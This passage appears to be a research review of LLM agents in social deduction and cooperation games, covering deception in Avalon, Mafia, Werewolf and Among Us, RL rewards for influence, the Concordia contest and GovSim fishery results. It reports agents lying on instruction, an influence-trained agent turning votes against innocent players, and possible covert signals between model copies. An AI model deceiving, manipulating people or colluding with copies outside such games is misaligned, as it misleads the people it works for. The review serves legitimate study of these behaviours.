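Before each turn, the program assembles a prompt for one agent with the rules, the agent's role, any secrets that come with the role, and the public record so far. It then checks that the model's reply is a legal move and adds it to the record. In the Avalon games of *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, a spy's prompt includes the other spy's name. When the spy has to write a message, the prompt ends with "Remember to deceive and create confusion while appearing trustworthy."

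A single word can cause an agent to misunderstand a game. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) at first asked agents in Mafia to "vote" both by day and by night. One mafioso mistook the night vote for the day vote, so the researchers changed the wording to "lynch" and "kill".

The studies also differ in when agents could speak. Each Avalon agent spoke once per proposed mission, in a fixed order, for about two sentences. Kao and colleagues let agents speak at any time during a day of two and a half minutes, using a separate prompt to make each agent repeatedly decide whether to send a message or wait. A spy has to say something under a fixed order, but in a free chat it can keep quiet and hope nobody notices. Kao and colleagues chose the free format because people talk that way, but they didn't run a turn-by-turn version, so we can't tell how much difference it made.

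In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) systematically varied the set-up of a version of Among Us that they built inside the video game Minecraft, with six crewmates and two impostors. With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, impostors won 60 per cent of 48 games against crewmates that kept a running summary of their beliefs about each player and chose one action at a time. They won only 25 per cent against crewmates that reread recent events and followed a longer plan. With Qwen3.6-27B, the same change slightly raised the impostors' win rate, from 44 to 52 per cent. Win rates therefore depend on the agents' memory and planning as well as on the model.

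The crew's win rate may also be a poor measure of how well it detects impostors. The crew won 105 of these 192 games, but only seven of those wins came from voting out the impostors. In the other 98, the crew finished its tasks first.

### What counts as a lie

An impostor who has just killed someone in the storage room might say "I was in the lab all round", which is false, "I was moving around a lot", which is evasive, or "Blue was near the body", which may be true and still mislead everyone. Researchers have to decide how to count each of these statements.

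Two studies of Among Us drew on the same theory of deception and got nearly opposite results. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers 1,100 text-only games and reports that impostors mostly equivocated instead of stating falsehoods, which gave them no consistent advantage. In the Minecraft games, Ahn and colleagues counted 4,492 deceptive speech acts, of which 4,124 (92 per cent) were falsifications and only 62 were equivocations.

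The models and settings differed, but how the statements were categorized probably matters too. Ahn and colleagues classed all 1,610 counter-accusations as falsifications. An impostor that calls Blue suspicious knows that Blue is innocent, but another coder might class such a vague remark as evasive. Kao and colleagues avoided the problem by defining everything a mafioso says as a lie, including true statements about who voted for whom.

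### Reputations in repeated Avalon

In most studies, agents start each game with no memory of earlier ones. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* reports on 188 games, including 50 in a row with the same five agents, all run by GPT-5.1. The program dealt new roles for each game and revealed them at the end. Each agent then assessed its own play and commented on every other player in notes that it carried into later games.

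The agents soon developed reputations. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he had been loyal and never after games in which he had been a spy. Some of this may be hindsight, since they knew his role when they wrote their notes. They also used these notes in discussion, referring to earlier games 105 times. By game 20, Alice and Diana had received the most compliments, and Bob and Eve the fewest. Over the remaining games, Alice and Diana together had 150 places on approved missions, 46 per cent more than the 103 for Bob and Eve.

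These reputations probably did not help the loyal players find their allies. All five agents were the same model with the same instructions, and the program dealt the roles at random, so Alice was as likely as Eve to be a spy in the next game. The agents mostly praised players who had turned out to be loyal, so Alice's good reputation may have come from the roles she happened to get early on. If so, the group treated players differently even though they were equally likely to be spies, much like the rowers who chose partners by colour. The agents did notice the danger, and in game 35 Bob warned that relying on past games "can be a trap".

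Memory as a whole may still have helped. In matched sets of 60 games with five to ten players, the spies won 40 games when agents had memory and 48 when they did not. If memory made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time. Any real effect could come from the agents' notes on their own mistakes as easily as from their opinions of one another.

Spies exploited trust within a game by letting early missions succeed and sabotaging later ones, as perfect spies would also do on the two-person missions. They did this in 9 of 12 games when the model was allowed a medium or high amount of reasoning before it answered, compared with 27 of 76 games when it was allowed a low amount. It is less clear whether they also exploited reputations from earlier games. A researcher could find out by comparing the win rates of spies with good and bad reputations.

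### Are models harder to catch than people?

Kao and colleagues compared 35 games of Mafia between GPT-4o agents with 28 games that other researchers had recorded between people recruited online. A second model, GPT-4-Turbo, read each transcript with the roles removed and named two suspects. The researchers treated its errors as a measure of how well the mafia had deceived. The table shows how often it named at least one of the two mafiosi:

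| Transcript up to | Games between models | Games between people |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |
| Average over all transcripts | 52% | 59% |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people, but the evidence is weak. The result reverses on day 4, though few games lasted that long. A gap as large as the one between the averages would arise by chance more than a third of the time even if all 198 transcripts were independent. They aren't, because the detector read the same games several times.

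The transcripts also differ in ways unrelated to lying. Games between models averaged almost 30,000 words, and games between people about 430. The researchers reply that length can't have overwhelmed the detector, because it improved as it read more days. That shows that reading more of the same game helps, but the long and short games may still differ in difficulty. The detector will also struggle if GPT-4o's villagers sound as wordy and guarded as its mafiosi, even if the mafiosi are ordinary liars.

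In a fairer test, people and models would play in the same games with the same limits on message length, and the other players would report whom they suspect.

### Better results without better guesses

Loyal players can win because they identified the enemy or because the enemy made a mistake. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, tried to distinguish these causes in Werewolf games with three werewolves among nine players, all run by a DeepSeek model. They used a separate program to estimate each player's role from what one agent was allowed to see, rather than relying on the agent's own statements about its beliefs. They then compared these estimates with what the agent did.

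The program updates its estimate that a player is a werewolf by adding a number to the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the player is a werewolf divided by the probability that the player is not. It calculates this number by multiplying the event's weight, its direction, and the credibility of its source, all of which the researchers set by hand. A villager starts by giving each of the eight other players a 37.5 per cent chance of being a werewolf, or log-odds of −0.51. An accusation with a weight of 2 from a player with a credibility of 0.5 adds 1, which raises the estimate for the accused player to 62 per cent.

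The agents played 200 games with these estimates in their prompts and another 200 without them, from the same starting conditions. The estimates raised the good side's win rate from 20.5 to 39 per cent.

Better inference seems the obvious explanation, but several results don't fit it:

- The agents chose the player at the top of the program's list of suspects only about 21 per cent of the time.
- When only the good side saw estimates, it won 25 per cent of games. When only the werewolves saw them, the good side won 31 per cent.
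- A prompt that pushed agents to follow the estimates more closely did not improve the win rate.

The estimates given only to the good side weren't very accurate either. Their top suspect was a werewolf 49 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 37.5 per cent by chance.

Part of the gain may instead have come from the witch, a good player who can poison one person, killing fewer innocent players. Without estimates, witches used poison 29 times, hitting 22 innocent players and seven werewolves. With estimates, they used it 11 times, hitting four innocent players and seven werewolves. Poison was too rare to account for the whole improvement, and Gao and colleagues leave the cause open. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the good side won only 30 of 100 games when the researchers repeated the condition with estimates while running more games in parallel.

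### Training models on the games

Unlike prompting, reinforcement fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further with rewards. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* tests several rewards on fairly small models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

The simplest reward, 1 for winning and 0 for losing, didn't work reliably. In Werewolf, the average reward rose as high as 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. A team can win or lose regardless of whether a particular message was sensible, so the reward gives the model little guidance about what to repeat. The Assassin, the one role that clearly improved, did so by taking less part in the conversation. It learned to give short, agreeable replies and save its effort for the final guess.

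#### Rewards for reading and influencing others

The researchers then directly rewarded two skills, *social reading* (inferring hidden roles) and *social influence* (changing what others do). Training raised one model's accuracy at guessing teams in Avalon from 55 to 78 per cent. To measure influence in the same game, the researchers had the other agents vote on a mission before and after reading the trained agent's message. Training raised the share of votes that ended as the agent wanted by 11 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model.

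An agent that misjudges other players' roles can hurt its team more if it is persuasive, because it may convince its allies to vote out the wrong person. In Werewolf, an untrained Qwen3-4B won 21 per cent of games as the good side, but only 12 per cent when prompted to plan how to influence others. When prompted instead to work out the hidden roles first, it won 30 per cent, and with both prompts it won 34 per cent.

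For full games, one model controlled all the players on a side, and its reward had this form:

reward = a × reading + b × influence + c × useful events − penalties

The researchers chose the weights a, b and c. Useful events include voting out an enemy. Penalties apply to badly formatted replies and illegal leaks of secret information. In nine-player Werewolf, the good side's win rate rose from about 10 per cent to at least 95 per cent. In Avalon, it rose from almost zero to between 65 and 75 per cent.

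Training rewarded the good side for identifying werewolves and getting others to vote them out, which is how that side wins Werewolf. The win rate is therefore closely tied to the reward, though the researchers present it as a separate test because winning itself was not rewarded. The result shows that the training worked, but it isn't strong evidence of a general social skill.

#### Transfer to new opponents

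The trained Werewolf team then played 100 games against each of nine opposing models. Its win rate ranged from 72 per cent against Kimi-K2.5 to 96 per cent against Qwen3-4B, so the team hadn't just memorised one opponent's habits.

The trained agent's teammates, however, were always copies of itself. Copies that train together could learn to recognize each other by a shared signal, such as a phrase that untrained werewolves don't use. There is no evidence that this happened, but testing against new werewolves wouldn't reveal it, because they wouldn't know the phrase either. Putting one trained agent among unfamiliar villagers would be a better test of whether it can cooperate with strangers.

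The trained agents coordinated their votes more effectively, so in that sense they became more cooperative as well as more successful. The results don't show how often they voted out innocent players. In another experiment, the same reward for influence taught an ally of the werewolf to turn votes against innocent players, and one model's side won 48 percentage points more often as a result.

The trained team also did better in blind ratings of complete games, averaging 2.5 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 1.4 before training. The paper describes the raters as people, but it also mentions an automated evaluator that overlapped with one of the opposing models, so a language model may have supplied many of the scores.

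### Does skill at one kind of game predict skill at another?

In *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten models play 22 games in five families. Six games have secret teams. The others are bluffing games, games of open alliances, repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and economic games such as bargaining. The models ranged from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5-mini, so the strongest current systems are missing. Every model played every role against the others, and the researchers gave each an Elo rating. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64 per cent of the time.

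Rankings in secret-team games closely matched those in games of open alliances, with a correlation of 0.88. This figure is imprecise because it rests on ten models and only two alliance games. The models ranked differently in the repeated, economic and bluffing games. For instance, Gemma3-4B came third at bluffing, and the much larger Gemma3-27B came last. Models that did well in secret-team games also tended to score high on tests of general knowledge and of reasoning about other people's beliefs, which suggests that success in these games partly reflects general ability.

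#### Winning is not cooperating

We can't tell from these rankings whether good players of secret-team games are also good cooperators, because outside the team games a model wins by outscoring its opponents. In bargaining, GPT-5-mini accepted 81 per cent of offers that gave it less than half, while GPT-4o rejected 78 per cent of such offers, giving up its own share to deny its opponent a larger one. Accepting these offers produces a larger total gain, but it counts against a model in the rankings because the opponent gains more.

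Agents on a secret team can give information to an opponent while trying to help their teammates. In Chameleon, most players know a secret word and give one-word clues to prove it, while one player, the Chameleon, has to bluff. GPT-4o never gave away the word in its clues, but its team named it in 96 per cent of the discussions that followed, usually while explaining why a clue looked suspicious. A caught Chameleon could still escape by guessing the word, and did so 63 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when nobody had named it. The players didn't account for the Chameleon reading the evidence they shared with their allies. Their prompt listed the Chameleon among the players in the discussion but didn't warn them that it would see what they wrote.

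Even within one game, the two sides require different skills. In Resistance, which is Avalon without Merlin, GPT-5-mini had the best rating of all ten models as a loyal player (1296) but only a middling one as a spy (1076). Ahn and colleagues found that models that did well as impostors usually also did well as crewmates (a correlation of 0.71 across twelve models). But the crewmates seldom won by identifying impostors, so the correlation may reflect general competence at moving around and finishing tasks.

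Advice didn't carry over well between games. He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write a strategy guide after playing against itself. A guide based on Werewolf raised the werewolves' win rate from 37 to 67 per cent. With a guide based on other secret-team games, the model's average rating fell by 13 points, although the margin of error included zero.

### Playing a part, or a tendency to deceive?

An agent that lies skilfully as a spy may be doing what the prompt asked, in a game whose rules allow lying. Alternatively, it may tend to deceive whenever deception helps it, and could do so outside the game too.

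The first explanation is enough for many of these experiments. The Avalon spies had explicit orders to deceive. Ahn and colleagues come closest to removing such orders, because one of their prompts contained only the rules and the agent's role. Impostors with this prompt won about as often as those given detailed examples of deception, so they didn't need coaching. But they still knew that they were impostors and that they had to hide it to win. Ahn and colleagues also caution that some of what they count as deception, such as pretending to do tasks, may simply be good play.

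To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the role and the reward for lying independently:

| Condition | An agent playing its part | An agent that deceives when it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Spy role, lying pays | Deceives | Deceives |
| Spy role, lying gains nothing | Deceives | Mostly honest |
| No spy role, lying pays | Mostly honest | Deceives |
| No spy role, lying gains nothing | Honest | Honest |

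The secret-team games here all belong in the first row, where both explanations predict the same behaviour. The third row gives the most useful control. For example, five agents could vote on maintenance projects while two of them privately earn more when a project fails. The information and payoffs would match those of a secret-team game, but in the prompt the experimenters would describe ordinary work, ask for honest reports and never mention spies or winning. If the two agents still misled the others, obedience to a role would no longer explain it.

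The prompt would also have to avoid telling the agents to maximise their earnings, since a model could take that as permission to lie. A model trained on text about Avalon might recognise a disguised version of the game, so the experimenter should check whether it treats the task as a game before drawing conclusions from its statements.

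## Whether behaviour carries over to new partners, games and wordings

An agent that shares in one simulation may do so only with one sort of partner, in one game, or in response to one phrase in its prompt, so its cooperation needs to be tested with other partners, games and wordings. Deception can be tested in a similar way. Rewriting Avalon as a vote on maintenance projects, for example, would show whether a model's deception depends on words such as "spy" and "mission".

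Three tests can separate these possibilities. The partner test keeps the game and replaces the other agents with unfamiliar ones. The game test keeps the incentives but changes the situation, for example from sharing a lake to sharing the housework. The wording test changes only the text, such as the language of the prompt. An agent can pass one test and fail the others.

### Why playing with copies proves little

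In self-play, an agent plays with copies of itself. The original GovSim fishery worked this way, with the same model behind all five fishers.

Consider three strategies for ten rounds of Baker's prisoner's dilemma. The first always cooperates. The second is tit-for-tat. The third uses a password: it cooperates in round 1 and defects in round 2, then cooperates for the rest of the game only if its partner did exactly the same. Their total scores are:

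| Strategy | With a copy | With tit-for-tat | With a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 20 | 20 | −20 |
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | 20 | −2 |
| Password | 18 | 6 | −2 |

The strategies score almost the same when they play with copies of themselves. Only tests with new partners show that anyone can exploit the first strategy and that the third rejects strangers who would have cooperated.

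Self-play may be an especially easy test for language models, because copies with the same prompt tend to make the same choice and so can coordinate without communicating. It also leaves the game and its description unchanged, so it doesn't show whether behaviour carries over to new games or wordings.

### Melting Pot and the Concordia contest

Joel Leibo and colleagues introduced Melting Pot in 2021 to test how trained agents perform with agents they didn't meet in training. The design separates the *substrate* (the game and its rules) from the *background population* (agents that the researchers prepare in advance). The agents under test, called *focal* agents, play alongside the background population.

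Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, applied this design to language-model agents. They report on a contest held at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2024. Agents wrote what they wanted to do in ordinary language, and a program called the game master decided what happened. There were five kinds of situation:

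- **Reality show:** contestants talk, then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt.
- **Pub:** friends with different favourites try to end up in the same pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly.
- **Haggling:** merchants negotiate the price of fruit.
- **Strike:** workers choose between striking and earning their wage. If enough of them strike, the boss raises everyone's pay.
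- **Alliance:** the elders of two villages negotiate a defence against raiders and have to keep their own villagers on side.

Each situation came in two modes. In *resident* mode, most of the agents were copies of the focal agent and a few were background agents, which tested whether the group kept cooperating when outsiders joined. In *visitor* mode, the focal agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the background agents' habits.

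Resident mode is still partly self-play, and two entries tried to exploit this. One tried to recognise its own copies so that they could cooperate. The other looked for colluding copies to work out which mode it was in. They came 20th and 23rd out of 26.

#### What the entrants could not see

The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The teams wrote only the code around the language model, such as its memory and prompts. Every agent ran on the same fairly small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win by paying for a better one.

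The teams had two months to test their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final versions on 14 held-out scenarios, which had new places, times, group sizes and background agents. Some background agents offered no real opportunity to cooperate. The five kinds of situation stayed the same, so this mainly tested whether behaviour carried over to new partners, though some details of each game also changed.

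Smith and colleagues call this arrangement a veil of ignorance, but unlike Rawls's veil, it hid the test scenarios from the agents' designers.

#### Scores and failures

An agent's score was its own return, rescaled so that 0 was the worst possible result in that scenario and 1 the best. The organisers treated this as a measure of cooperation because they designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains it could share with others. The link is imperfect, since one team described its agent as manipulating opponents' reasoning by repeating and altering what they said. The score also doesn't show how evenly the agents divided their gains.

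The average score was 0.43. Agents came close to 0.9 in one scenario but did poorly in most. Only five entries clearly beat the organisers' baseline, the rational agent, and most of the others did about as well or worse.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each situation with the skills it seemed to require. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower where they needed to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. The best entries differed most from the baseline in their skill at persuasion. However, the labels overlap a good deal. Persuasion applied to every situation except haggling, so part of its apparent effect could be due to haggling being easier.

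The logs showed agents losing track of their goals or making selfish decisions. Several teams also complained that their agents said one thing and then did another.

#### The best entry drops to last place

In the final, the five best entries and the baseline played with one another. The table shows their Elo ratings before and during the final, along with their places in the final under three voting methods that all gave the same order:

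| Entry | Rating on held-out scenarios (place out of 26) | Rating in the final | Place in the final by voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 | 1st |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 | 2nd |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 | 3rd |
| super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 | 5th |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 | 6th |
| MegaMind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 | 4th |

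MegaMind, which picked a personality to counter each opponent, fell from first place to last when ranked by Elo rating, and to fourth when ranked by voting. The winner, taehun_cgcal, looked for common ground with the other agents while also considering its own profit.

The ranking before the final was not very secure. Only 26 points separated first place from fifth, a lead that implies winning about 54 per cent of the time. The eventual winner had ranked anywhere from second to thirteenth, depending on how the organisers combined the results. MegaMind's fall relative to the baseline is more striking. Its success with one set of unfamiliar players was a poor guide to how it would do with another: its earlier rating implied that it would beat the baseline about 65 per cent of the time, but its rating in the final implied 46 per cent.

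Several teams reported much higher scores in development than on the held-out scenarios. They may have tuned their agents too closely to the public versions. But entrants said the organisers changed the evaluation model partway through the contest, so the two sets of scores may not be comparable.

### Strong and weak models in one fishery

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) varied the models, whereas the contest had varied the code around a single model. They first repeated parts of the GovSim experiment from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024), then put strong and weak models in the same fishery.

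| The five fishers | Average months survived | Average catch per agent (tons, at most 120) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 120.0 |
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 119.4 |
| 5 GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 20.0 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 | 32.3 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 95.9 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | 43.1 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 24.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 | 23.6 |

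GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 were practically indistinguishable in self-play, but with one weaker partner, the DeepSeek groups always lasted the full year and the GPT-4-turbo groups never did.

The GPT-4-turbo groups may well have stuck to a limit that is safe only when the lake is full. In one run that Curvo and colleagues print, GPT-4o-mini took 20 tons in the first month, before the agents could talk, while the other four took the sustainable 10 each. That leaves 40 tons, which double to 80, so the safe catch is now 8 tons each. If everyone keeps taking 10, the stock drops to 60 tons at the start of the third month and 20 at the start of the fourth, when the agents empty the lake. The GPT-4-turbo groups lasted three or four months, which fits this pattern. In self-play, GPT-4-turbo agents never had to recover from another agent's mistake.

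Curvo and colleagues conclude that strong models can steer weaker ones towards sustainable fishing. The conversations partly support this, because GPT-4o-mini reduced its catch after the others objected. But by then the damage could be too great. With two agents taking 20 tons in the first month, the safe catch for the second month falls to 6 tons each.

#### How much three runs can show

Curvo and colleagues say they ran each new experiment five times, but their averages for the mixed groups are consistent with three runs. For the group with two GPT-4o-mini agents, they describe runs of 3, 4 and 12 months, which average 6.3.

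Three runs per group can support only a very large difference. A group that survives half the time will survive three runs in a row one time in eight. The sharpest contrast in the table is between DeepSeek-V3 with one weak partner, which succeeded in all three runs, and GPT-4-turbo, which failed in all three. Even that split would arise by chance one time in ten if the groups were equally good. With five runs each, the chance of a split that clean would be less than one in a hundred. The 6.3-month average for the group with two weak agents is hardly informative because it combines two early failures and one complete success.

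Piatti and colleagues ran each simulation five times and turned off the randomness in the models' word choice. Repeated runs can then be almost identical. The five GPT-4o-mini agents, for example, caught exactly 20 tons each every time. This makes the result easy to reproduce, but more runs with the same prompt would give little evidence of what would happen if the researchers changed a sentence in it.

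### From fish to rubbish

Curvo and colleagues changed the game but not its mathematics by replacing the lake with a shared house. Rubbish builds up every month, and each of five housemates decides how much of it to take out, which uses up their time. If the rubbish reaches 100 units, the house becomes unlivable. Leaving rubbish for the others corresponds to overfishing.

The table shows the average number of months survived in this game and in three versions of the fishery. In one version, the fishers were reminded what would happen if everyone took too much. In another, the prompts were in Japanese.

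| Model | Fish | Fish, with reminder | Fish, in Japanese | Rubbish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | – | 11.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | – | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 12.0 | – | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12.0 | – | 12.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 | – | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 | – | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 7.7 | – | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 | 12.0 | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12.0 | 1 | 12.0 |
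| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 11 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 | – | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12 | 12.0 |

Eight of the models that ruined the lake also played the rubbish game, and seven of them lasted longer there. If each model played each game three times, as the averages suggest, the eight together survived the full year in none of 24 lake runs and 16 of 24 rubbish runs. That gap is too large to put down to chance, although three runs are too few to judge any one model.

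Curvo and colleagues attribute the difference to loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. A simpler possibility is that the model tends to name large numbers, which is selfish in the fishery but helpful in the house. It would then empty the lake and clean the house without any concern for the group. Researchers could check this by asking the fishers how many tons to leave in the lake instead of how many to take.

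The conversations changed too. In one run with DeepSeek-V3, the housemates agreed that everyone would take out 12 units of rubbish a month and that one of them, in rotation, would take out an extra 5. Such schemes came up only in the rubbish game. Curvo and colleagues think the models may have learned this from how people share household chores. If so, the models were applying a fairness norm from their training data that the payoffs alone didn't prompt.

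In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine language models each play two repeated social dilemmas, a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Both games used the same background stories, but every model cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers measured cooperation. An agent in the public goods game can contribute half its money and be scored as half cooperative, while in the prisoner's dilemma it has to either cooperate or defect. When only full contributions counted as cooperation, GPT-4o's score in the public goods game fell considerably, but the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 changed little. Backmann and colleagues also suggest that listing defection among the options, as the prisoner's dilemma does, makes it look acceptable.

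### Changing the words

#### Giving the limit or explaining the principle

The reminder in the fishery helped most of the weaker models, taking four of them from one or two months to the full twelve. Piatti and colleagues based it on the moral principle of asking what would happen if everybody did the same, but it also stated the largest catch per agent that the lake could sustain, so an agent could follow this number without thinking about anybody else.

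Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tried to separate the effect of the number in the reminder from the effect of its ethical principle. They found that the benefit came mainly from the number, and that prompts with explicit figures consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. So a model that fishes sustainably with this reminder may not be able to work out the limit for itself in a new game where the prompt doesn't state it.

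Silverio and colleagues also found that a newer model with just 14 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, could cooperate well enough to sustain the lake. Piatti and colleagues had found that only the largest models did so, and Curvo and colleagues confirmed this for most of the same models. The newer model is a fifth of the size of Llama-3-70B, which failed within two months when it had no reminder.

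Training for reasoning may partly explain this. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models with such training did better in GovSim than general-purpose models of similar size. Older models also benefited more from explicit limits, while newer ones handled implied limits better. The gap between wordings may therefore keep shrinking as models improve.

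#### The fishery in Japanese

Curvo and colleagues expected Japanese prompts to make agents more cooperative because Japanese culture values the group, but found no significant difference. Survival stayed almost the same, and GPT-4o's drop from 12 months to 11 is too small to mean much with so few runs.

The harvest differed between English and Japanese prompts, although the survival results don't show this. In Japanese, DeepSeek-V3's average catch fell from 119.4 tons per agent to 85.8, while GPT-4o's rose from 71.3 to 87.4. (The paper's own table of differences gives a smaller fall for DeepSeek-V3, of 23.2 tons.) DeepSeek-V3's catch in English varied by only a few tenths of a ton between runs, so a fall this large probably isn't noise. But Curvo and colleagues don't report how much the Japanese results varied. The translation itself could also have caused some of the change, because they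 translated the prompts by machine and a non-native Japanese speaker checked only part of them.

#### Adding a moral reason to cooperate

Backmann and colleagues compared a neutral version of each dilemma with three versions that made cooperation the ethical choice. In one, business partners had signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In another, rival companies could violate their users' privacy to win customers. In the third, manufacturers chose between a cheap, polluting product and a safe one. The researchers ran every combination of conditions five times, with opponents that always cooperated or always defected.

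On average, the models cooperated 17 per cent of the time in the neutral version (range 0 to 34 per cent) and 41 per cent of the time with a moral setting (range 7.9 to 76.3 per cent). GPT-4o's rate rose the most, from 20.1 to 68.1 per cent, while Qwen-3-235B's rose only from 0 to 7.9 per cent.

The ranking of the models changed much less than their behaviour. The rank correlation between the two versions is about 0.91, so a model that cooperated more than most in one version usually did so in the other. We can therefore learn something from a neutral experiment about which models are more cooperative, but it is a poor guide to how often they will cooperate in a richer setting.

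A moral setting adds people who could be harmed, so it changes more than the game's wording. When a company violates privacy, its users suffer as well as its competitor, and a model that takes them into account is responding to a real difference. Yet most models cooperated most when only a business partner stood to lose, and least when users would be harmed. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the relationship between the agents mattered, since they were partners in the first case and competitors in the second.

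The researchers also tested the effect of wording alone by writing three paraphrases of two of their prompts and giving them to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Cooperation changed by only 1.8 percentage points on average. This is reassuring, but the test covered only two models and two set-ups. DeepSeek-R1 also defected almost all the time in the prisoner's dilemma, so a paraphrase could hardly have made it less cooperative.

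#### Splitting ten dollars

In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money, and the other has to accept. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, gave this decision to eight models. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each version ten times, for up to 100 answers per model in each condition. They also varied the amount, the unit and the *system prompt*, the general instructions that a model receives before the user's message.

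Most models usually split the money equally. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an equal split when the wording, amount or unit changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash was much less stable, and gave away far more when the researchers wrote "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin", although the two mean the same thing.

Short system prompts made little difference for most models, but longer ones taken from commercial assistants sometimes had a large effect, even though they weren't written for dividing money. DeepSeek's prompt made several models more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini, while Claude's prompt had no significant effect. Companies usually run their agents with long instructions like these, so a result from a minimal laboratory prompt may not hold once a model is part of a product.

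Some of the variation could be measurement error. Each model answered in its own words and then converted its answer into numbers, so a model that misread its own text would look inconsistent. Using a separate judge for all eight models would have reduced this risk.

### Which tests have covered hidden information

In the fishery, the rubbish game, the moral dilemmas and the dictator game, agents know their own position and how payoffs work. The repeated games also reveal everyone's past actions. There is less evidence from designs that hide some of this information, and it differs between the three tests.

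Researchers have tested agents with new partners in games with private payoffs and in games with secret teams. Liang and Xu had nine models bargain with one another when only the buyer knew the demand. DeepRole played Avalon with people. The fine-tuned Werewolf team played against nine opposing models, but never with unfamiliar allies.

Tests of whether behaviour carries over to new games have mostly used games without hidden roles or payoffs. Baker hid some information about the payoffs from agents during training, but not in the final test. In games with secret teams, He and colleagues tested whether written advice from one game helped in another, and found no clear benefit. This is weaker evidence than a test of whether an agent's own behaviour carries over.

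The main evidence on wording for hidden positions is Deck and colleagues' comparison of languages, in which groups prompted in Spanish failed to agree far more often than groups prompted in English. The effect was much larger than that of paraphrasing in the open dilemmas. The two studies used different models, and a translation changes more than a paraphrase does. But agents behind the veil also had to reach a unanimous decision by talking, which gives small differences in wording more chances to matter, and agents in secret-team games depend on talk even more.

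Researchers could most easily start filling these gaps in games with private payoffs. They could take Erdogan and colleagues' bargain over one item, keep the same costs and values, and present it as a used car, a month's rent or a freelance fee. The fair price would be the same in every version, so any change in the split would come from the description.

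## Whether the simulations match human behaviour

An agent that behaves consistently with new partners, in new games and under new wordings may still behave nothing like a person. This matters when researchers use simulated societies to draw conclusions about human societies, for example about which rules people would accept or whether fines would stop free-riding. Such conclusions depend on the agents behaving as people do in the same experiment, and on people behaving in the experiment as they do outside it.

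### Averages, spreads and changes over time

A simulation can match people's average behaviour, the spread around that average, or the way behaviour changes over time. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) shows the difference with a public goods game. Four players each get 20 points per round for ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each point contributed returns 0.4 points to every player, so the group receives 1.6 points but the contributor receives only 0.4. In human experiments, players contribute about half their points in the first round and about 15 per cent in the last.

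When people give about half on average, individual contributions still vary widely. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) found that in a similar game played only once, 21 per cent of people gave nothing, 21 per cent gave everything and 13 per cent gave exactly half. One of Bin Tareaf's models, Qwen3-14B, averaged half in the first and last rounds of every run. This matches the human average at the start but not the later decline, and the model's contributions show no sign of the variation found among people.

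What a simulation must match in human behaviour depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. Matching the average contribution is enough to estimate what a new community fund will collect in its first month. The simulation must match the spread of contributions to predict how many people will give nothing, and their change over time to predict whether the fund will last.

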